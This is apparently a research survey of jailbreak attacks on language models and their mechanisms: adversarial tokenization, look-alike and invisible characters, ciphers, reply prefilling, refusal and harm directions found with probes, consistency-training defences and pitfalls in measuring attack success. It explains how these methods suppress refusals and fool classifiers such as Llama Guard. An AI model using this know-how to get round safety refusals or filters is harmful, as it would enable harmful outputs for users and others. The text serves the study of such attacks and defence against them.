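Llama 3's tokenizer always cuts "penguin" as [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] is just as valid and decodes to the same word (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). As with payload splitting, each gap between characters doubles the number of ways to cut a string, so a string of $n$ characters has at most $2^{n-1}$ segmentations. The limit is 64 for "penguin" and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ for a request of 60 characters. The true number is lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary.

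### Changes that alter the bytes

Computers store text as bytes, and both ways of splitting "penguin" into tokens represent the same seven bytes. Some other changes alter the bytes, even though a human reader would either miss them or still understand the text easily.

| Version of "penguin" | Same bytes? | What a person sees | Does the change survive as plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut as [peng, uin] | Yes | penguin | No |
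| Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin "e" | No | penguin | Yes |
| Invisible character after "pen" | No | penguin | Yes |
| Misspelling | No | pengiun | Yes |

The Latin "e" takes one byte in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, while the Cyrillic letter that looks like it takes two. A zero-width space is invisible on the screen but takes three bytes. Putting either character inside a word also breaks up familiar tokens, because the tokenizer's merges no longer match. If a model fails to refuse such a text, the cause could be the unusual characters, the unusual token boundaries or both.

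The defences differ too. Running the tokenizer again doesn't remove a Cyrillic look-alike, because the letter is in the text itself. A service can convert look-alikes to the Latin letters they resemble and delete invisible characters before the model reads the prompt, but converting every Cyrillic letter would garble Russian text.

### How much the model still understands

Models see almost nothing but canonical tokenizations in training, so they might not understand text segmented any other way. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* with three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. They cut the prompts either at random or into single characters and measured how much of its normal performance each model kept.

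| Share of normal performance kept | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models seem to treat the odd segmentations as misspelled text. When a prompt was split into single characters, base models followed its gist but answered with misspellings, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Chat models replied in normal English, and most of that improvement appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model imitates the apparent errors in the prompt, while a chat model has learned to reply in its own style.

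Pretraining also contributes. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared OLMo-2-7B's internal activations for different segmentations of the same prompt over the course of pretraining. In most layers the activations moved closer together as training went on but never became identical, and in the final layer they moved further apart.

How well this works depends on the language as well as the model, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026). The paper also notes that researchers have shown the effect on safety only for English.

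### Refusal can fail before understanding does

Geh and colleagues measured the distance between a segmentation and the canonical one by counting the new tokens needed to get from one to the other. For example, going from [p, enguin] to [peng, uin] takes two. They asked small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 15 multiple-choice questions, using 128 random segmentations at each distance. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, so a segmentation near the canonical one loses little of the meaning.

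They then did much the same with one harmful request and scored the replies with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that gives 0 to a refusal or useless reply and up to 1 to a specific, helpful answer. Scores were generally lowest for the canonical tokenization. Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell, much as success peaked at codes of intermediate difficulty in Huang and colleagues' experiments. OLMo 2's mostly kept rising. In terms of the earlier product $R \times C$, the models still understood the request at distances where they had begun to answer it. A single request is weak evidence for the shape of the curve, but the larger test supports the same conclusion.

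For that test, Geh and colleagues used a search that starts from a random segmentation and repeatedly makes small changes that make an agreeable opening more likely. They ran it on the 520 AdvBench requests and compared it with attacks that add text, such as GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves wording to place around the request.

| Mean StrongREJECT score on AdvBench | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
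| Canonical tokenization | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial tokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |

Changing the segmentation alone raised the score at least sevenfold on every model. It was the most effective of these attacks on Llama 3 but not on the other two models. The scores average the quality of the replies, so 0.275 doesn't mean that 27.5% of the requests worked. When GPT-4o mini judged the same kind of replies, the share with its highest harm rating rose from 1% to 24% on Llama 3 and from 0.6% to 6% on Gemma 2.

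The segmentations found against Llama 3 also affected Llama Guard, although nobody had optimised them to fool it. Llama Guard is a separate model that uses the same tokenizer and labels requests as safe or unsafe. It labelled 3% of the AdvBench requests as safe in their canonical form and 16% in the altered form.

### Who could use this attack

A chat provider's tokenizer converts whatever the user types into canonical tokens, so an adversarial segmentation pasted into a chat window would reach the model as an ordinary request. To carry out the attack, the attacker needs an interface that accepts token numbers or a copy of the model to run. Searching for an adversarial segmentation also requires the model's probabilities, which many providers withhold. An attacker who uses random segmentations doesn't need the probabilities but still needs a way to submit tokens.

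A service that accepts token numbers can turn them back into text and tokenize that text again. Geh and colleagues warn that this isn't a perfect solution because the conversion loses information. In Gemma 2's vocabulary, for example, 8,381 pairs of tokens decode to the same string. This loss inconveniences a customer who chose a particular token on purpose, but it doesn't help an attacker, because the new tokens depend only on the text, which is a plain harmful request.

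Nobody can enforce this step on open-weight models. But a person who runs a model can also prefill its reply, which is simpler and worked on all 50 open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues tested. Adversarial tokenization therefore adds little to the practical danger.

Cutting the same text into different tokens is mainly useful as an experiment. When a request in Base64 or a cipher gets through, the unfamiliar text, the work of decoding, the format of the reply and any added role or examples may all have contributed. Here the words, their order and the instructions stay the same, so any change in refusals has to come from the segmentation. This makes it a very clean case of mismatched generalization. However, a new segmentation also makes the text somewhat harder for the model to read, so a good experiment needs to separate this general loss of comprehension from the effect on refusals.

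### The missing refusal signal

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, made that separation by comparing adversarial segmentations with random ones. They first showed that the effect of segmentation varies widely, which gives a search many different effects to select from. In twenty harmless sentences, they split one token at a time and measured how each split changed the probability of a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation only about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. But in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

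The main tests used the chat version of OLMo-2-7B and 200 AdvBench requests. With canonical tokens, the model gave no unsafe replies. Random segmentations with 21 to 40 extra tokens produced unsafe replies in 22.8% of attempts, and the search raised the rate to 40.0%, so much of the weakness does not depend on the search. These rates are probably somewhat high, because the judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged too many replies as unsafe. In a check by hand of 56 replies it had flagged in an earlier run, only 39 were truly harmful answers.

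Wolf and colleagues then used probes, which are simple classifiers, to examine the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained a "refusal probe" to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "topic probe" to sort harmful prompts into six subjects, such as fraud or malware. They trained both probes only on canonical prompts.

| Probe accuracy on 63 new harmful prompts | Canonical | Random, same number of extra tokens | Adversarial |
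|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probe | 100% | 60.3% | 31.7% |
| Topic probe | 76.2% | 57.1% | 58.7% |

Under attack, the refusal probe labelled 68% of the harmful prompts as harmless. The topic probe's accuracy was still well above 35%, the score from always guessing the largest category.

The topic probe lost over two fifths of its advantage over guessing, but random segmentations reduced its accuracy just as much. Only the refusal probe did worse with the searched segmentations than with random ones, misclassifying 18 more of the 63 prompts. So changing the segmentation damages both kinds of information, and the search adds damage specific to refusal.

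A probe can show that a signal is missing, but it can't show whether this causes the unsafe replies. To test this, Wolf and colleagues took 80 attacked prompts that had produced unsafe replies and added a refusal direction to the model's activations while it answered. They computed this direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The model then refused 79% of the prompts and gave unsafe replies to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size caused no refusals and left 92.5% of the replies unsafe.

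The parts of the model that turn the signal into a refusal evidently still worked, but the altered tokens hadn't activated them. Adding the signal isn't a usable defence, because in an earlier run it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

### Training the model to ignore the segmentation

If the problem is that a model has learned from only one segmentation of each text, training it on others may help. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for question answering in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. Random segmentations lowered the accuracy of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%, while models fine-tuned on varied segmentations lost much less accuracy. They did not measure refusals.

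Wolf and colleagues used a method called consistency training to protect refusals. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and gave it each prompt in canonical tokens. The model in training received the same prompt in other segmentations, which on average had 3.6 times as many tokens, and learned to respond as the frozen copy had. One version of the method minimises

$$\sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, y_{<j})\right)$$

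where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $c$ the canonical prompt, $s$ another segmentation of it, and $y$ a reply that the frozen copy wrote. The sum compares the two models' predictions at each position $j$ of the reply. Another version matches the models' internal activations at the end of the prompt. Neither needs anyone to label prompts as harmful or to write refusals.

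Only the prompt is re-segmented. The right reply depends on the prompt's text, which is the same in every segmentation, so the segmentation adds no information about the reply. In principle, a model can ignore the segmentation and predict the reply just as accurately.

Re-segmenting the reply, unlike re-segmenting the prompt, would make the model predict an arbitrary choice. If the next word is "penguin" and the training data splits it in one of two ways with equal probability, even a perfect model can give each version only half of the word's probability. This adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the lowest loss it can reach. The model also learns to produce unusual segmentations itself. In one run with heavily re-segmented replies, 42% of the tokens the model wrote departed from the canonical tokenization, compared with fewer than 0.1% when only the prompts varied.

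The proof concerns the best possible model, and actual training did cost accuracy. These are the results for the version that matches predictions:

| | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before training | 40.0% | 32.0% | 38.5% |
| Attack success after training | 2.0% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −3.9 points | −2.4 | −10.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −3.3 points | −7.5 | −9.2 |
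| Following instructions (IFEval) | −4.6 points | −21.6 | −22.7 |

On OLMo, fine-tuning itself seems to account for much of the loss. A control model that learned from the frozen copy's replies without any re-segmented prompts lost 2.0, 4.2 and 6.7 points on the same three tests. The two smaller models' scores fell sharply, especially in following instructions. Matching activations could do even more damage, and Gemma lost 54 points in mathematics that way. Llama also became more cautious, refusing 19% of a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, up from 6%.

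### Why harmless prompts were not enough

About 28% of the training prompts in these runs were harmful requests. When Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo on harmless prompts alone, the attack's success rate fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%. The rate was 32.5% in the control without re-segmented prompts, so the small improvement may have had nothing to do with segmentation.

The harmless training did bring the segmentations closer together in the final layer, where it removed about three quarters of the distance between the model's activations for an attacked harmful prompt and for its canonical form. Yet the refusal probe still detected only 33.3% of the attacked prompts, compared with 31.7% before training and 92.1% after training on the mixture.

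This is probably because the frozen copy rarely refuses harmless prompts. Training on them teaches the model to preserve what it needs to give helpful answers, but not the refusal signal. The activations can become much more alike overall while the small part that controls refusal stays wrong. Training on harmful prompts teaches the model to preserve refusals, even without labels, because the frozen copy refuses those prompts in their canonical form.

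Consistency training taught Llama to ignore segmentation much more reliably for the kinds of request it was trained on than for new ones. The 200 test requests came from the same collection as the harmful training prompts. Wolf and colleagues also tested Llama on requests from another collection, WildJailbreak, sampling several replies to each. Training reduced the attack's success rate from 39.4% to 2.2% on the original collection, but only from 32.4% to 16.1% on WildJailbreak.

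Geh and colleagues argued that fully fixing this weakness might require safety training during pretraining, because later training uses too little data to teach a model to refuse a harmful request however it is segmented. Wolf and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since 700 steps of fine-tuning removed most of the problem on OLMo. Some failures remained on WildJailbreak, so a milder version of the argument could still be true, in which a short round of fine-tuning can teach refusal across segmentations but works less well on unfamiliar requests.

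The protection did extend to random character substitutions, one change that alters the bytes. Eight substitutions in each harmful request raised the original OLMo's rate of unsafe replies from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training on the mixture, the rate was at most 1%, although the training included no misspelled prompts. This result fits Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat unusual segmentations as misspellings. It also makes the training more useful in practice, because anyone can type a misspelling into a chat window.

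Training to match predictions left OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to BEAST, an attack that searches for a string to append to the request. BEAST's success rate rose from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma. Matching activations at the end of the prompt lowered its success rate on all three models, but damaged Gemma's performance in mathematics more than any other version did.

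## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

When an attack succeeds, the model may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the difference matters for defence. A developer can use a harm signal that is present but doesn't affect the reply, but has to restore a missing one first. In the re-segmentation experiments, the signal that normally leads to a refusal was largely missing. Researchers have looked for similar signals under other attacks, mostly in small open models.

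### Reading a signal and changing it

For every token, each layer of a model produces an activation, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds something to the activations it receives, and the model computes its logits from the last ones. A linear probe tests whether an activation $h$ contains information about a property such as harmfulness. It computes

$$\sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

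where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples and leave the model itself unchanged.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading. An activation often contains more numbers than there are examples to fit the probe to, so the probe can match almost any set of labels on those examples, even arbitrary ones. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports that probes for questions that are politically sensitive in China can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on shuffled labels. The two differed only on topics left out of training, where the real probes kept 91% to 100% accuracy and the shuffled-label probes fell to chance.

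In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) caution that any probe may detect a real signal that has no influence on the reply. In an earlier study by Frank, probes detected political sensitivity about equally well in four models, with 94% to 99% accuracy. Yet Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its replies to politically sensitive questions, while GLM-4-9B answered them accurately 88% of the time.

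To find out whether a signal affects the reply, researchers have to change the signal and let the model continue. They also need controls, because a large enough change to the activations disrupts almost any behaviour.

### One refusal direction or several

The best-known intervention comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It uses the average difference between the activations for two groups of prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which follows their method, computes a direction for each layer as

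$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ is that layer's mean activation over prompts that the model refuses and $\mu_{\text{answered}}$ its mean over prompts that the model answers. With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, the two tests are

$$\text{removal: } \tilde{h} = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r} \qquad\qquad \text{addition: } \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\hat{r}$$

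Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from a two-number activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Addition moves the activation along the direction by $\alpha$. Arditi and colleagues found that removal suppressed refusals of harmful requests and that addition made models refuse harmless ones, so the direction influences refusal.

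These tests don't show that it is the only such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. The regions are cones, made up of all the combinations

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

of $k$ perpendicular directions $b_i$. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Any one direction from such a cone could pass both of the earlier tests, so the two findings are compatible. Being perpendicular doesn't make two directions separate mechanisms, however, because later layers can combine them in nonlinear ways. As Ifebi and colleagues note in their review of this work, researchers have to account for nonlinear effects before they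 can call two mechanisms distinct.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that several directions jointly control safety behaviour in Llama 3 8B, although one dominates. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and because a request was too vague. The categories had distinct directions, and those for safety and content policy were more like each other than like those for lack of ability or vague requests. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both refusals overall and over-refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus others that shape how the model words each kind.

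### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A model usually refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so the average difference between the two groups could reflect the harm, the coming refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by including harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

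Researchers read the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the control tokens that end the user's turn. They chose these positions because chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when those control tokens were missing. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful prompts that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful prompts. By the end of the whole prompt, they resembled those for harmless prompts that it answered. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second. The directions for harmfulness and refusal also differed. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

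Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task on which the two would have opposite effects. They described a user's request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues give these as the typical outcomes:

| User's request | Activations unchanged | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
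|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as baking a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No (direction added) |

The harmful request gives better evidence about the refusal direction than the cake request, where the answer stayed at "No" and the direction may have had no effect. With the harmful request, the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger impression of harm would do.

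However, answering "No" to this question is not the same as declining to answer it, as a reader pointed out under Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting the tokens that models use to refuse. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply.

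Jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, but with some methods the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its harmfulness signal. In these cases the model still represented the request as harmful but answered it. Other attacks seem to weaken the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions and reports that jailbreaks suppress one or the other before the model writes its first token. In its plot of prompts by the strength of both signals, different classes of attack fall in separate regions.

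### From a harm signal to a refusal

If harm and refusal are separate signals, something in the model has to connect them. Frank looked for this connection among the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads. The experiments used pairs of similar prompts, one sensitive and one not, such as questions about what happened in 1989 at Tiananmen Square and at the Berlin Wall.

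In Frank's account, a "gate" head in the middle layers responds to sensitive content, and "amplifier" heads in later layers strengthen the resulting signal towards refusal. Qwen's gate attended mainly to the sensitive words, or to punctuation when the prompt contained no such words. The amplifiers attended mostly to formatting and position.

To identify the gate, Frank measured how much less likely a model was to give the ordinary reply to a sensitive prompt than to a non-sensitive one. Frank then swapped one head's activations between the two prompts and recorded how much this gap changed. In a separate test, Frank disabled the gate to see whether the later heads contributed less to a refusal.

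| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed by giving the gate its ordinary activation | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Effect of giving it the sensitive activation on an ordinary prompt, as a share of the gap | 0.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Later heads that contributed less without the gate | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small, but the one in Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data produced an effect as large. Frank swapped activations for only ten of Qwen's heads, so a stronger gate could exist among the others. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, disabling Qwen's gate weakened the later heads' contribution by 10.5%, compared with an average of 3.9% and a maximum of 7.7% for ten random heads at similar depths.

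Intervening on the gate alone hardly changes what the model writes. Human raters judged that Phi-4-mini refused 33 of 33 harmful requests normally and 32 of 33 when Frank intervened on the gate. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. In Gemma, intervening on several groups of heads at once stopped only one of 30 refusals. The name "gate" therefore rather overstates the role of this head, which helps to start a process involving many others.

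### The same circuit under a cipher

Frank also tested this circuit on requests encoded with a random letter-substitution cipher, taught through examples in the prompt, much as in Huang and colleagues' attack. Each model received 120 encoded prompts, which were politically sensitive questions for Qwen and mostly harmful requests from HarmBench for Phi and Gemma. Frank measured how strongly the activations pointed along a fixed direction that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, then swapped the gate's activation again and recorded how the signal along that direction changed.

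| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in plain text | 142.3 | 37.1 | 97.6 |
| Signal in cipher | 48.5 | 4.3 | 28.9 |
| Fall in the effect of giving the gate its ordinary activation | 70% | 99% | 99% |

Under the cipher, the sensitive prompts looked much like ordinary ones at the gate's layer, so the gate had little to respond to. In Phi, the signal rose again in layers after the gate. The model may have decoded the request's meaning too late for the gate to use it, but Frank leaves this open because the late signal could also come from processing the cipher.

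Frank also inserted the gate's plain-text activation while the model read the encoded prompt. Phi's refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, which suggests that the later parts of the circuit still worked. An automatic check counted these refusals, and no person verified them. The same procedure produced no refusals in Qwen, even with ten heads. This is weak evidence about Qwen, because by the same check it had refused only 9 of the 120 questions in plain text.

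The signal also fell by more than the loss of information about harm can explain. In Qwen, ordinary questions in plain text scored 110.5, compared with 48.5 for encoded sensitive questions. Ordinary questions contain nothing sensitive to detect, so the cipher must have lowered the score for other reasons as well.

A bigger difficulty is that the models mostly tried to decode the text or treated it as a puzzle, rather than giving a harmful answer. In terms of the earlier product $R \times C$, they may have understood few of the requests. The test shows that a cipher can keep a harm signal from reaching the gate, but not that the models understood a harmful request and missed the harm. Late decoding would fit the refusals that Rivasseau saw with reasoning switched on, but Frank did not test this explanation.

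### What prefilling breaks

With prefilling, the model can almost certainly read the request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activation at the prompt's last token, then prefilled the models' replies with a short agreeable phrase.

| | Refused, no prefilling | Refused, with prefilling | Probe score, harmful requests answered | Probe score, harmless requests |
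|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.12 |

A token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, so nothing in the reply can change the prompt's activations, and the attack could not have removed the harm signal from them. The signal's strength still had to be measured, and Kwon found it about as strong for the requests that the models answered under attack as for those they normally refused. With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The refused requests tended to have somewhat higher harm scores, so the signal still had some influence when the opening did not fully determine whether the model refused.

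Kwon next tried to restore refusals by changing the model's activations during the reply. Replacing the activation at the start of the reply with an average activation from harmful prompts restored refusals in every case. But an average activation from harmless prompts did the same, so the replacement had merely disrupted the attack. Adding only the harm direction had a smaller but more specific effect. It restored refusals in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

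Adding the harm direction over the first half of the reply restored refusals in 42% of cases, the same as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The "first half" in the paper's title covers only the prefilled phrase and about seven more tokens, because Kwon generated just 18 tokens after that phrase. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding about the opening. Changing only the newly generated tokens restored almost no refusals.

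A better method was to add the average difference between the model's state when refusing and its state under attack. This restored refusals for 74% of new harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 69% in Phi-3-mini, compared with 0% and 2% for random changes of the same size. In Qwen, it raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. Returning the model's early activations to a refusing state can therefore still make it refuse after a prefilled opening.

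To test how prefilled words influence the rest of a reply, Kwon blocked the reply's early tokens from attending to them. Refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens. In the base model, which has had no safety training, the same block reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control block left it at 64%. Prefilling therefore seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, as Lyu and colleagues argued, and not by switching off a special safety mechanism. After the block, the safety-trained model shifted more probability towards refusals than the base model did, so safety training contributed to the shift, but Kwon judges its contribution to be small.

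### Harm or alarming words

A probe might detect alarming vocabulary instead of harm. Kwon tested for this by sorting existing prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained or suggested such words, with 120 prompts in each group.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refused | Mean probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 100% | 0.98 |
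| Harmless but alarming in wording | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless and ordinary | 8% | 0.04 |

Kwon describes the comparison between the first two rows as stripping out the trigger words, but the rows contain different AdvBench requests, not edited versions of the same ones. The model refused every request in both groups, presumably because it recognised the harm from their meaning. Because it refused them all, the test could not reveal a small effect of vocabulary. SmolLM2, which refuses less often, did show one, refusing 66% of the harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without.

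Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, so the probe may also have learned that collection's typical phrasing. On harmful prompts from another collection, its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. The probe also read activations at the end of the whole prompt, which Zhao and colleagues found reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. If Kwon's probe had mainly detected coming refusals, it should have given high scores to the alarming but harmless prompts, because Qwen refused more than half of them. Their average score was only 0.23, so the probe probably responded at least partly to harm.

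These results are also relevant to smuggling. If a model refuses harmful requests that contain no trigger words, an attack that splits up sensitive words must make the meaning of the whole request harder to recognise, or weaken the link between that meaning and refusal. Hiding the words from a keyword check would not be enough.

### No single pattern of success

A harm signal found under one attack is only weak evidence that it will be present under another. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods, including prefix injection and the replacement of letters with look-alike characters. For five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict from the model's activations on a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. On the kinds of attack used in training, the probes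 were at least 70% accurate for all five models and over 80% accurate for three of them.

Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. Only Ministral-8B, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, gave consistently better results. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

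Part of this could have a simpler explanation. A probe can score well just by recognising which method a prompt uses, because some methods succeed far more often than others. Recognising familiar methods wouldn't help with an unfamiliar one, even if all jailbreaks worked the same way inside the model. Kirch and colleagues partly answer this concern by using the probes to change the models' activations. The changes made the models more or less likely to comply, as intended, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour.

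The changes were larger and more reliable with nonlinear probes. A linear probe adds up the contributions of separate features, while a nonlinear one can also account for combinations, such as a feature that matters only when another is present. If the features behind a successful jailbreak are partly nonlinear, adding or removing one direction will not capture all of them.

### Which attacks weaken which signal

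The evidence suggests that some attacks make the model worse at detecting harm, while others stop it from refusing even though it still detects the harm.

| Attack | Harm signal from the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Strong, and unaffected by the attack | Kwon, six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning to accept harmful requests | Almost unchanged | Zhao and colleagues, open chat models |
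| Letter-substitution cipher | Much weaker when it reaches the gate | Frank, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B |
| Encodings that the model can't decode | Lost | Kwon, an exploratory test on small models |
| Unusual token boundaries | Much weaker, with some information about the topic left | Wolf and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B |

If a model can't decode Base64, the harm signal is missing because the model has no harmful meaning to recognise. That isn't a failure of safety training, and the model can't give a useful answer either. An encoding is dangerous when the model decodes it well enough to answer but not early or clearly enough to refuse. Huang and colleagues found that attack success peaked at codes of intermediate difficulty, which suggests that such encodings exist, but nobody in these studies traced the harm signal through a successful attack of that kind.

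Refusal suppression is less well documented than prefilling. It leaves the request in plain English, so the harm signal should stay strong while the refusal signal weakens, as Zhao and colleagues found with some jailbreaks. But the harm signal isn't guaranteed to stay intact as it is under prefilling, because the added rules come before the end of the prompt, where they can alter the activations that lead to a refusal.

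It is also unclear how far these findings apply to frontier models. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads in all of them, but did not confirm that these heads formed the same circuit. In each of four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model. Refusal may be spread over more heads in larger models, or the method may be worse at finding the important ones there.

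Kwon found that prefilling was less effective on Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of harmful requests. Blocking attention to the prefilled words removed harmful content but no longer brought refusals back. In Frank's small test of 24 political questions, refusals rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, and the contribution of the leading head also fell sharply. If a circuit can change this much between versions from one developer, we can't assume that another developer's closed model has it. Testing for it requires access to the activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

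## How attack success is measured, and where the numbers mislead

Most evidence about attacks on closed models comes from counting replies. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply judged harmful. Nguyen and colleagues, whose benchmarking study showed how far keyword matching can mislead, write it for $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts at each as

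$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \leq K\,\right]$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{i,t}$ is the model's reply on attempt $t$, and the judge $J$ gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. One successful reply is enough, so a prompt that fails 19 times and then works scores the same as one that works every time. Researchers choose the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, and each choice can move the result by tens of percentage points while the model and the attack stay the same.

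### The requests

Some requests in these tests are not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to compare 17 jailbreak methods. With no attack, the success rate was 31% for Llama 2 7B and 52% for Vicuna 7B. One request was for an explanation of how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can give without breaking any provider's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

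AdvBench, the source of many figures in earlier sections, is repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts, so that one subject accounts for nearly 5% of a model's score.

### One attempt or many

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

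$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An attack with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Published comparisons don't always account for the number of attempts. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported that sampling replies under many different settings succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the sampling attack was allowed 392 replies per request, while GCG was allowed one. With 392 replies, even a 1% chance per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

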